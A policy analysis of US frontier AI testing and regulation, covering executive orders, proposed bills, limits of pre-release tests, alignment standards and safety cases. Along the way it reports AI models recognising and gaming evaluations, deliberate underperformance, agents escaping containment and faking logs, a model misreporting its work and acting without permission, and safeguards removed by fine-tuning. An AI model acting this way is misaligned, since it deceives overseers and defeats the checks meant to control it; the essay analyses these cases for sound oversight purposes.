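The order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model, so under the order a company can avoid NSA testing before release by withholding its model. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight. This is partly true because the NSA will write its benchmark and set its threshold whether or not companies agree, and it could run the benchmark on any model it can buy access to or download.

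A company may still feel it has little choice. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but refers in its subtitle to "mandatory implications". The government is a large customer, and it would have a say in who gets a model first, a power that an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute criticised. It also has other ways to hurt a company. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for two of its models after researchers got around their safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), though this is an article on a small news site.

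This kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a legal duty. It falls hardest on companies that want federal contracts or are already in dispute with the administration, and a court has little to review when a company nominally volunteers. The order gives companies no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on it in court if an agency kept a model for 45 days.

### The August framework

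The 60 days ended on Saturday 1 August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House said the following Monday that it had finalized the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start to use it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that officials planned to meet the industry. A few days earlier, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, had listed the open questions, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary.

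The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026). It is not publicly known which companies have joined or which models have been reviewed. There may be good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but they don't apply to the number of reviews, their typical length or the names of participating companies. Without those facts, the public can't tell whether the framework has changed any releases.

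The White House Accord of September commits six companies to internal controls and an external auditor but creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump said the companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

The most developed proposal, and one of the oldest, is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Sen. Hawley and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have classified facilities and long experience with nuclear weapons. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, every developer above a compute threshold would have to take part before putting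 a model on the market. The tests would cover dangers such as loss of control and an adversary using a model as a weapon.

A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by ObjectSecurity, a security vendor. That minimum equals the FRONTIER Act's maximum for one violation. The penalty is for failing to meet the programme's obligations, so a developer that handed over its model and cooperated fully could apparently still release it after an alarming result.

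The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress the data it needs for later regulation, so its first tests are mainly a way to gather evidence. Within 360 days, the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight, which might include standards, certification and licensing, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, which works on the danger of AI far more capable than humans, welcomes the bill but objects that monitoring American developers isn't enough if someone abroad can build such a system.

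Gathering evidence first is reasonable because a government that hasn't tested many models can't know what score should block a release. But even if Congress passed the bill quickly, a binding standard would need the department's proposal and then a second law, and developers could release several generations of models in the meantime.

Other proposals followed the incidents of summer 2026. Mills lists the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, among the measures that would impose mandatory requirements. Reps. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill of 10 November would require government review before release. On 19 November, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence).

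The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check their work. The announcement doesn't specify whether the outsiders would run their own tests or review the company's. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the legislative text, so they may not have decided.

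Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in an essay of 30 November. He proposed independent safety tests and government authority to block models the tests show to be unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). His support is notable because his company would have to obey such a law. However, he says Anthropic already does many of the things he proposes, so the law would burden it less than a rival that does none of them.

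| | Who tests | Subject | Can the developer decline? | Can a bad result block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, using the NSA's benchmark | Cyber capabilities | Yes | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Loss of control, weaponization and other severe risks | No | Apparently not by itself |
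| Amodei's outline | Independent testers | Safety of the most advanced models | No | Yes |

Compulsory testing can fail if the tester has too little capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations, under which CAISI couldn't block a release and a developer could go ahead once a deadline had passed. If CAISI didn't finish in time, a model could be released without a complete evaluation. Without a deadline, though, an understaffed CAISI could hold up every model in the country. To avoid both problems, Congress would have to fund enough testers or let the government rely on private ones.

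Opponents also argue that delays help China. The length of the delay depends on how long the tests take and whether they run alongside work the developer would do anyway. A 30-day test might delay the release by a few days if it starts while the developer is still building its product, but by the full 30 days if it starts after the product is finished.

### What a passed test can show

A test that finds a dangerous ability is usually convincing. If a model writes working code that breaks into a well-protected server, it has that ability. If testers find nothing dangerous, the model might be safe, but they might also have been unlucky, hurried or deceived.

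#### Abilities the testers didn't find

*Elicitation* is testers' term for getting a model to perform as well as it can. The result depends on the instructions, the software tools, the time allowed and any extra training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They found that most improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

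Repeated attempts matter as well. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5% of attempts. A tester who gives it one try at each task will report a score of 5%, which sounds reassuring. If an attacker can try 50 times and see which attempt works, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

A model might also underperform on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the ability. This is a fairly strong answer to the worry about hidden abilities, provided that testers are allowed to fine-tune the model and someone can write good demonstrations. Permission to fine-tune depends on the testing agreement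 or the law, and good demonstrations get harder to write as models become more capable than their testers.

Testers can also leave a margin for error by treating a model as dangerous when it comes close to a threshold. That helps with moderate errors, but nobody knows in advance how large the margin should be.

#### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in use if the model behaves differently when it thinks the situation is real. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to identify which of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from evaluations and which came from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The models were better at spotting tests when the records showed an agent using tools, the kind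 of work that causes most concern.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether models do in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. The true improvement is therefore probably smaller than the measured one, though it is unclear by how much.

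By February 2026, the problem had arisen in practice. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and saw no egregious misbehaviour, according to Anthropic's system card. But the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. A law that required an outside alignment test before release would have to specify what happens if the tester reports that it can't reach a conclusion.

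Testers can partly remedy this by building their scenarios from records of real use, which are harder to recognise as tests. In 2025, Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the internal signals that seemed to represent awareness of being tested. The model then behaved somewhat worse in some cases, which suggests that the original results had made it look better than it was. Suppressing these signals requires access to the inside of the model, so a government tester that can only send questions and read answers can't do it.

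A model may act differently when it knows it is being tested, but this distorts tests of ability less than tests of behavior. The model still can't solve a hacking challenge that is beyond it, and fine-tuning can expose some deliberate failures. Governments can therefore put more trust in tests of ability.

#### Rare failures

Suppose testers run 3,000 realistic tasks and see no serious misbehaviour. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in a thousand tasks. A model that carries out 10 million tasks a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, testers would need about 30 million clean runs on tasks that resemble real ones.

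Testing before release can't show that a model is as reliable as people expect an aircraft to be. It can find common problems, but monitoring after release has to catch the rest. This limit matters less for ability tests, which check whether a model can help make a weapon at all.

#### Changes after release

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations, although some testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days. No plausible definition of a frontier model release would have triggered a government retest for this update, even though it noticeably changed how GPT-4o treated its many millions of users.

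Users can change a model too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A company can monitor such a service for abuse, but nobody can monitor what users do with published weights. The relevant test for an open-weight model is therefore the one without safeguards, because some users will run it that way.

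A law could require a new test after any substantial modification. It would also need to require one when a model gains new tools, because a model that was harmless as a chatbot may cause harm once it can send email and spend money. The difficulty is writing a rule that covers these changes without requiring a month of tests for every weekly update.

#### Use inside the company

Pre-deployment testing usually means testing before release, but developers start running a model months earlier. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed all happened during testing, so requiring more tests without better containment could increase the risk of such incidents.

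Several groups therefore want checks to begin earlier. In a 16 September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate to require independent evaluation of models before both internal and external deployment. California Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a 4 December proposal from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would require independent tests before a system is "used or deployed".

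The start of internal use is hard to define because developers save and try out versions of a model throughout training, and testing a model requires running it. A workable rule could apply once the company gives the model something it could do damage with, such as internet access, permission to change important software or a role in training the next model. Earlier tests could take place in a closed environment, contained more or less strictly depending on how capable the previous model was.

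Amodei's outline includes risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally. An assessment before training has to be a forecast, since there is no model to test. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a frontier model to train its successor, to give researchers more time for safety tests and security work, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Most testing proposals protect the public only from the finished product, so a company can still use an untested model to build the next one. The delay addresses this weakness.

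Testing is still useful despite these limits. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart, its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way around the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to find one for the newer model. Tests like these make models better, but a company that advertised a government test as proof of safety would be claiming much more than the test can support.

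### Secret and public results

The NSA's benchmark is classified, and CAISI can also test in classified facilities. Classification lets a test include questions and answers that no government would publish, such as those needed for a good test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. Secret questions also stay useful for longer, because developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. The 40 challenges in the o1 evaluation were public, so a later model could have been trained on solutions to them.

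These arguments support keeping the questions secret, but the case for keeping the results secret is weaker. A score that reveals a flaw should stay private until the developer has fixed it, and a detailed account of what a model can do might attract people who want to misuse it. But customers, state officials and other researchers need at least the outcome. Without it, they can't compare a developer's transparency report with what the government found, and the developer could publish a reassuring summary that its government testers know to be wrong.

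Secrecy also makes it hard to detect favouritism or pressure. An administration could set the threshold just below the model of a company it is in a dispute with, or overlook a poor result from a company it favours. There is no evidence that this has happened, but neither the order nor the agreements give outsiders any way to check.

Voluntary testing makes it harder for testers to publish what they find, because a developer that expects a critical report has a reason to stop taking part. This may help explain why CAISI's most critical detailed report is about a Chinese company whose consent it didn't need. A law requiring developers to take part would remove this problem, because they couldn't withdraw.

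A sensible compromise would be to keep the tasks secret but publish the subject of each test, the number of tasks, the score, the scores of comparison models, whether the safeguards were on and how long the testers had. The o1 evaluation included much of this information without giving attackers any obvious help. For the most sensitive subjects, the government could publish only that it had tested the model and whether the result exceeded the threshold. Even that would be more than the public now knows about the August framework.

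## Standards for alignment and for acceptable risk

Testing can measure how often an agent exceeds its instructions, but a law needs a standard to determine whether that is too often. No US statute sets a standard for alignment. The FRONTIER Act sets one for acceptable risk in a single sentence, and much would depend on that sentence if the bill passed.

### What an alignment rule would have to say

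Suppose Congress barred developers from releasing any frontier model that takes significant actions its user hasn't authorized in more than one of every 100,000 tasks. The wording of that rule would be at least as hard to get right as the number.

A user who asks an agent to fix a failing program will object if the agent deletes the test that the program fails, but probably won't object if it updates an outdated component. The request mentioned neither the test nor the component, so the rule would need some way to work out what people intend but don't write down.

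An alignment standard would also have to specify whose intentions take priority when they conflict. When a user asks for help with a nerve agent, the developer wants the model to refuse, so the developer's limits have to come before the user's wishes. But a developer might want its model to hide a flaw from a regulator. A model that did this reliably would be well aligned with its developer and would pass a standard based on the developer's intentions.

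If a standard limited unauthorized actions to 1 in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about 300,000 test runs without a violation to show compliance with 95% confidence. The developer could still pass because the tasks were easy or the model recognized the test. At 10 million tasks a day, the limit would allow 100 unauthorized actions a day. That is tolerable if each one updates a component, but not if one copies the model's weights to an outside server. A sensible rule would set separate limits by severity, though the strictest limits would be the hardest to check.

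Even a rule that solved these problems might not keep AI under human control. Hours after Amodei set out his proposals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that a fully aligned system could still escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

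### Process, measurement and outcome standards

American drinking-water rules use three kinds of standard. An *outcome standard* sets the result to achieve, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's limit of 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre. A *measurement standard* specifies how to test, such as the laboratory methods the agency approves for measuring arsenic. A *process standard* specifies steps to follow. Viruses and some parasites are hard to count in treated water, so the agency requires utilities to filter and disinfect the water instead.

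The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, has an example of each.

| Kind of standard | Example in the FRONTIER Act | How a dangerous model could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A large developer must have a framework for setting risk thresholds, assessing models against them and reviewing the results | The developer completes every step and releases the model despite a bad result |
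| Measurement | Before finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary must apply any relevant methods the department has published | The test is accurate, but no particular score counts as failure |
| Outcome | A very large developer's safeguards must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | The assessor estimates the risk wrongly |

The bill leaves most of the measurement to the licensed verification organizations that would assess very large developers. Each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, subject to minimum requirements from Commerce, so two organizations could measure the same company differently. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests that CAISI could supply shared methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

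Companies also set outcome standards for themselves. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on the company's alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's comparison amounts to a rule that a new model should be no worse than the last one. A company can apply that rule fairly easily by running the same tests on both models, but the rule sets a low bar if the previous model was poorly aligned.

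### NIST and CAISI guidance

Most federal guidance on these questions comes from NIST and CAISI, and all of it is voluntary.

| Document or programme | Main kind of standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Process | Published January 2023; the White House called in July 2025 for a revision to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change |
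| Generative AI Profile | Process | Published July 2024 as a companion to the framework |
| Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models | Process | Second draft January 2025; apparently never finalized |
| Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models | Measurement | Draft January 2026; apparently not yet final |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Process and technical compatibility | Launched February 2026; first comment periods closed by April |
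| Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response | Process | Published 16 October 2026 |

The AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company assigns responsibility for risk, works out where a system could cause harm, measures the risks and decides what to do about them. The framework deliberately lets each organization set its own *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Two companies could therefore both follow the framework and make different decisions about whether to release the same model.

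NIST still bases newer guidance on the framework. A preliminary draft from December 2025 combines it with the agency's cybersecurity framework, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

The Generative AI Profile applies the framework to models that produce text, images and software. It lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, invented facts and privacy violations, but not loss of control. It suggests more than 200 actions for managing these risks. In Texas, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law can cite substantial compliance with the profile as part of a defence.

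The misuse guidance is closer to the frontier AI laws. It advises developers to predict how people might misuse a model, protect the weights, measure the danger, and release the model only once they have managed the risk adequately. It doesn't set a threshold for adequacy. It also concerns people misusing an obedient model, so it doesn't cover most alignment problems.

The benchmark draft explains how to choose an automated test, run it and report the result with its uncertainty. In July NIST also launched a testbed that evaluates models on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Withholding the data stops developers from training on the answers. Both projects should make scores easier to trust and compare, which a regulator would need before choosing a passing score.

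CAISI's work on agents is mainly about security and *interoperability*, the ability of systems from different companies to work together. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists agents that function securely on behalf of their users among its aims. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes support for industry-led standards, open protocols and research into how agents prove their identity. An identity standard would let a bank check which agent is asking for a transfer and whose agent it is, but it wouldn't stop an agent from misusing access that its owner had properly given it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects such standards to influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions, so they may bind some companies without a new statute.

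### Definitions of control and deception

The October practices, which NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote together, contain the closest official US wording on misalignment. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight.

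An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The Hugging Face intrusion qualifies because nobody told the agents to attack the company. If an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in an email, that isn't in itself a control incident, because the agent was following an instruction. The distinction is useful because better security should fix the email problem, while an agent that breaks into another company on its own needs different training or much tighter containment.

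The definition covers only part of alignment. The GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged their anger compromised no controls, so it would not count as an incident. The definition also depends on each operator's rules. If one laboratory forbids its agents to install software and another allows it, the same installation may be an incident only at the first. Including implicit policies reduces these differences, but investigators then have to work out what the operator would have wanted.

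NIST is considering a two-part update to its main incident-response publication, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't use the word "alignment", but it addresses the subject indirectly. Its definition of catastrophic risk has a clause on "evading control", and its definition of a critical safety incident has clauses on loss of control and deception. The state laws have similar clauses.

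These clauses have some odd limits as a standard of alignment. The deception clause covers only deception of the developer, so GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty with users about its work wouldn't be reportable under it, even on a large scale, unless the model was also deceiving OpenAI to get around its oversight. The clause also refers to a model "using deceptive techniques" to subvert controls, so a developer may have to infer the model's purpose from its behaviour. A faked log is good evidence of a purpose to deceive, but a wrong summary of a long task might be either deception or a mistake.

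The framework rules differ slightly, because they require a developer to set thresholds for whether a model has a *capability* that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds cover whether a model could evade control, but not directly whether it tends to. Suppose two models can both escape a test environment, but in realistic trials one does so in 10% of runs and the other never does. Both have the capability, but the difference in their behaviour is what matters for alignment. Under the bill, that difference would matter mainly when someone judged whether the developer's safeguards were good enough.

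None of these clauses sets a maximum rate of evasion or deception. A developer could find serious deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, describe the result accurately in a transparency report and release the model without breaking the reporting rules. For very large developers, the acceptable-risk test would be the main check on whether the release was reasonable.

### The order on "woke AI"

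The federal government has set a direct standard for the output of AI models, but only for models it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and neutral and nonpartisan, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

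These are outcome standards, and the order applies them regardless of how much computing power a developer used. The Office of Management and Budget issued instructions in December 2025, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem, the vendor has to pay for removing the model.

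The principles vary in how easy they are to check. One failure the order cites is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which a tester can check against the historical record. Testers have no similar way to decide whether an answer about affirmative action is neutral. The order treats DEI as dogma, which many people would dispute, so the meaning of neutrality may depend on who is in government. The order partly addresses this by letting vendors be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations, which in practice turns a standard for outputs partly into a disclosure rule.

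The order and the frontier AI bills also address different dangers. Both concern whether a model behaves as someone wants, but compliance with one standard is almost no evidence of compliance with the other. A model that answers every political question impeccably could still break into a server to finish a task, while a model with strong political leanings might never exceed its permissions.

### How much catastrophic risk is acceptable

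The FRONTIER Act's test for acceptable risk asks whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It takes into account the probability and magnitude of both. The natural way to apply it is to compare expected values:

expected harm = probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a model will bring $2 billion of benefits in a year and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model fails badly. The two sides are equal when the probability is

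$2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 500.

So the assessor has to know whether the model's yearly risk of disaster is above or below 1 in 500. Nobody can measure that directly. Ruling out a higher risk with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 disaster-free years of operating comparable models. Counting tasks instead of years doesn't help much, because at 10 million tasks a day, a yearly risk of 1 in 500 means one disaster in about 1.8 trillion tasks.

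An assessor would probably rely on expert estimates, which could easily differ by a factor of 100. Whether that difference changes the verdict depends on the benefits.

| Chance of a $1 trillion disaster | Expected harm | Model with $50 million of benefits | Model with $2 billion of benefits | Model with $20 billion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Fails | Passes | Passes |
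| 1 in 500 | $2 billion | Fails | Breaks even | Passes |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Supporters of the test can reply, in part, that an assessor doesn't always need an exact probability, because in some cases every plausible estimate leads to the same verdict. But the table's last column shows that the test allows more danger as a model becomes more valuable. A model with $200 billion of expected benefits could have almost a one-in-five chance of causing the disaster and still pass on the arithmetic alone. An assessor would presumably refuse to approve it, but the definition doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability.

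Other industries use ceilings on risk. US aviation guidance treats a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if it is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, however profitable the aircraft is. A ceiling protects people who bear the risk without sharing much of the benefit. It doesn't make the risk easier to measure, though, and aircraft engineers have the advantage of decades of failure data and parts they can test separately.

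The benefit side of the calculation is also uncertain. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that older models can't provide. If an older model can already provide 97% of the $2 billion, the new model adds only $60 million, which is less than the expected harm even at 1 in 10,000. The bill also doesn't specify whose forecast of the benefits to use or what period it should cover, and a developer would have an obvious interest in choosing optimistically.

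The bill also weighs all of a model's benefits against only its catastrophic harms. Suppose the model with $2 billion in benefits causes $1.5 billion of small frauds and has an expected catastrophic harm of $1 billion. It passes because its benefits exceed its expected catastrophic harm, even though the expected net loss to society is $500 million. The calculation leaves out the frauds, though other laws may deal with them.

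A model can also pass while its developer leaves out a cheap safeguard. If a model has $2 billion of benefits and $1.8 billion of expected catastrophic harm, a $50 million safeguard that would halve the harm is worth buying. But the definition doesn't clearly require the developer to buy it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. American negligence law often uses a stricter test, set out by Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Adding that test to the bill would help, because assessors can often judge how much a safeguard reduces risk even when they can't estimate the total risk.

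Defenders of the bill can answer that companies already make this judgment every time they release a model, but privately and usually without putting a number on anything. The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks without a single formula when it approves medicines. That comparison supports the general approach, but the agency has trial data from hundreds or thousands of patients, and no equivalent trial exists for an AI catastrophe.

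The phrase "adequate to ensure" may matter more than the formula. If it requires the developer to show that the benefits outweigh the risk even on a pessimistic estimate, the $2 billion model fails until its developer provides better evidence or stronger safeguards. If the assessor may use a middle estimate, the model might pass. Commerce could specify which estimate to use when it sets minimum requirements for assessments, and that rule would be more useful than an official probability of disaster.

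### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a way to judge risk without a single reliable number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step.

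Suppose a developer claims that a training run won't lead to an intrusion into an outside system. It estimates a 1 in 10 chance that the model will try to escape during the run, a 1 in 20 chance that an attempt will get past the containment, and a 1 in 20 chance that the monitors will then miss it. Multiplying these gives

1/10 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1 in 4,000.

A reviewer should first ask whether the steps are independent, because a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to hide. If the monitors miss half of the models that escape, the risk is 1 in 400, ten times higher. The Hugging Face investigation gives good reason to worry about this, because agents there both broke out and faked parts of their logs. Breaking the argument into steps lets a reviewer see where the original estimates are weakest, but it doesn't make them correct.

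Other industries have long used safety cases. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people, even though engineers had completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the work was poor and that the people doing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could easily make the same assumption about its model.

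OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, though the company calls that an aspiration and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover containment, monitoring, and training that avoids rewarding bad behaviour. For example, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits that block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, because the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good to them.

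The review process partly addresses the Nimrod problem. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that someone from another team must write a dissenting report, in which they look for flaws in the argument and independently estimate the risk, and that the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

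All of these reviewers work for OpenAI, though auditors would have enough access to check the case. The guidelines also leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express noted. thezvi, who is usually critical of the company, thought full implementation would be far better than current practice but might not be enough.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It also acknowledged that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. Its current safety cases therefore depend heavily on containment during training. This approach is probably right for now, but it becomes harder to sustain once a model is on sale, because customers want agents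 that can use the internet.

A law that required safety cases would still need a test for accepting them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open what risk is acceptable. Safety cases would improve the evidence used to apply the FRONTIER Act's test, but they can't replace the test.

### Setting standards now or waiting

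King argues that Congress shouldn't write today's technical criteria into a statute. The numbers in those criteria may be wrong for future models, and the model may stop being the right thing to regulate if most of the danger comes from how customers modify and use it. Developers can also train a model to do well on a fixed test without improving the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

Measures of AI capability are still unsettled, as OpenAI's latest proposal shows. The company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability level, and would base those levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely next tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to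 compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reported, citing TechCrunch.

One reason for the first problem is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with 500 bits of total uncertainty, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

2^(500/250) = 4, while 2^(500/200) ≈ 5.7.

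A legal threshold of 5 would treat the two models differently for no good reason. Regulators could avoid this by measuring uncertainty per character on the same text, but the figures would still not reflect the gains from reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published results, because they come from its internal code.

These are good reasons not to fix a numerical alignment limit in a statute in 2027, but weaker reasons to delay every standard. Serious incidents are already happening, and developers are deciding which models are aligned enough to release using tests that outsiders can't repeat. OpenAI itself has asked Congress for mandatory requirements, including testing standards and independent assessments, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company also argues that standards can create shared definitions of good evidence,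 according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. If each company keeps its tests private while waiting for better ways to measure alignment, there will be little shared evidence for developing them.

Drinking-water law suggests that when regulators can't reliably measure a danger, they can reasonably require precautions that they can verify. An inspector can check whether a training cluster has a live internet connection, whether agents can alter their own logs, and whether an unanswered alert pauses the run. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks could include such precautions, and Commerce would review them every year. They would cost developers money and slow some research. A few would soon look outdated, but a regulation is easier to correct than a statute.

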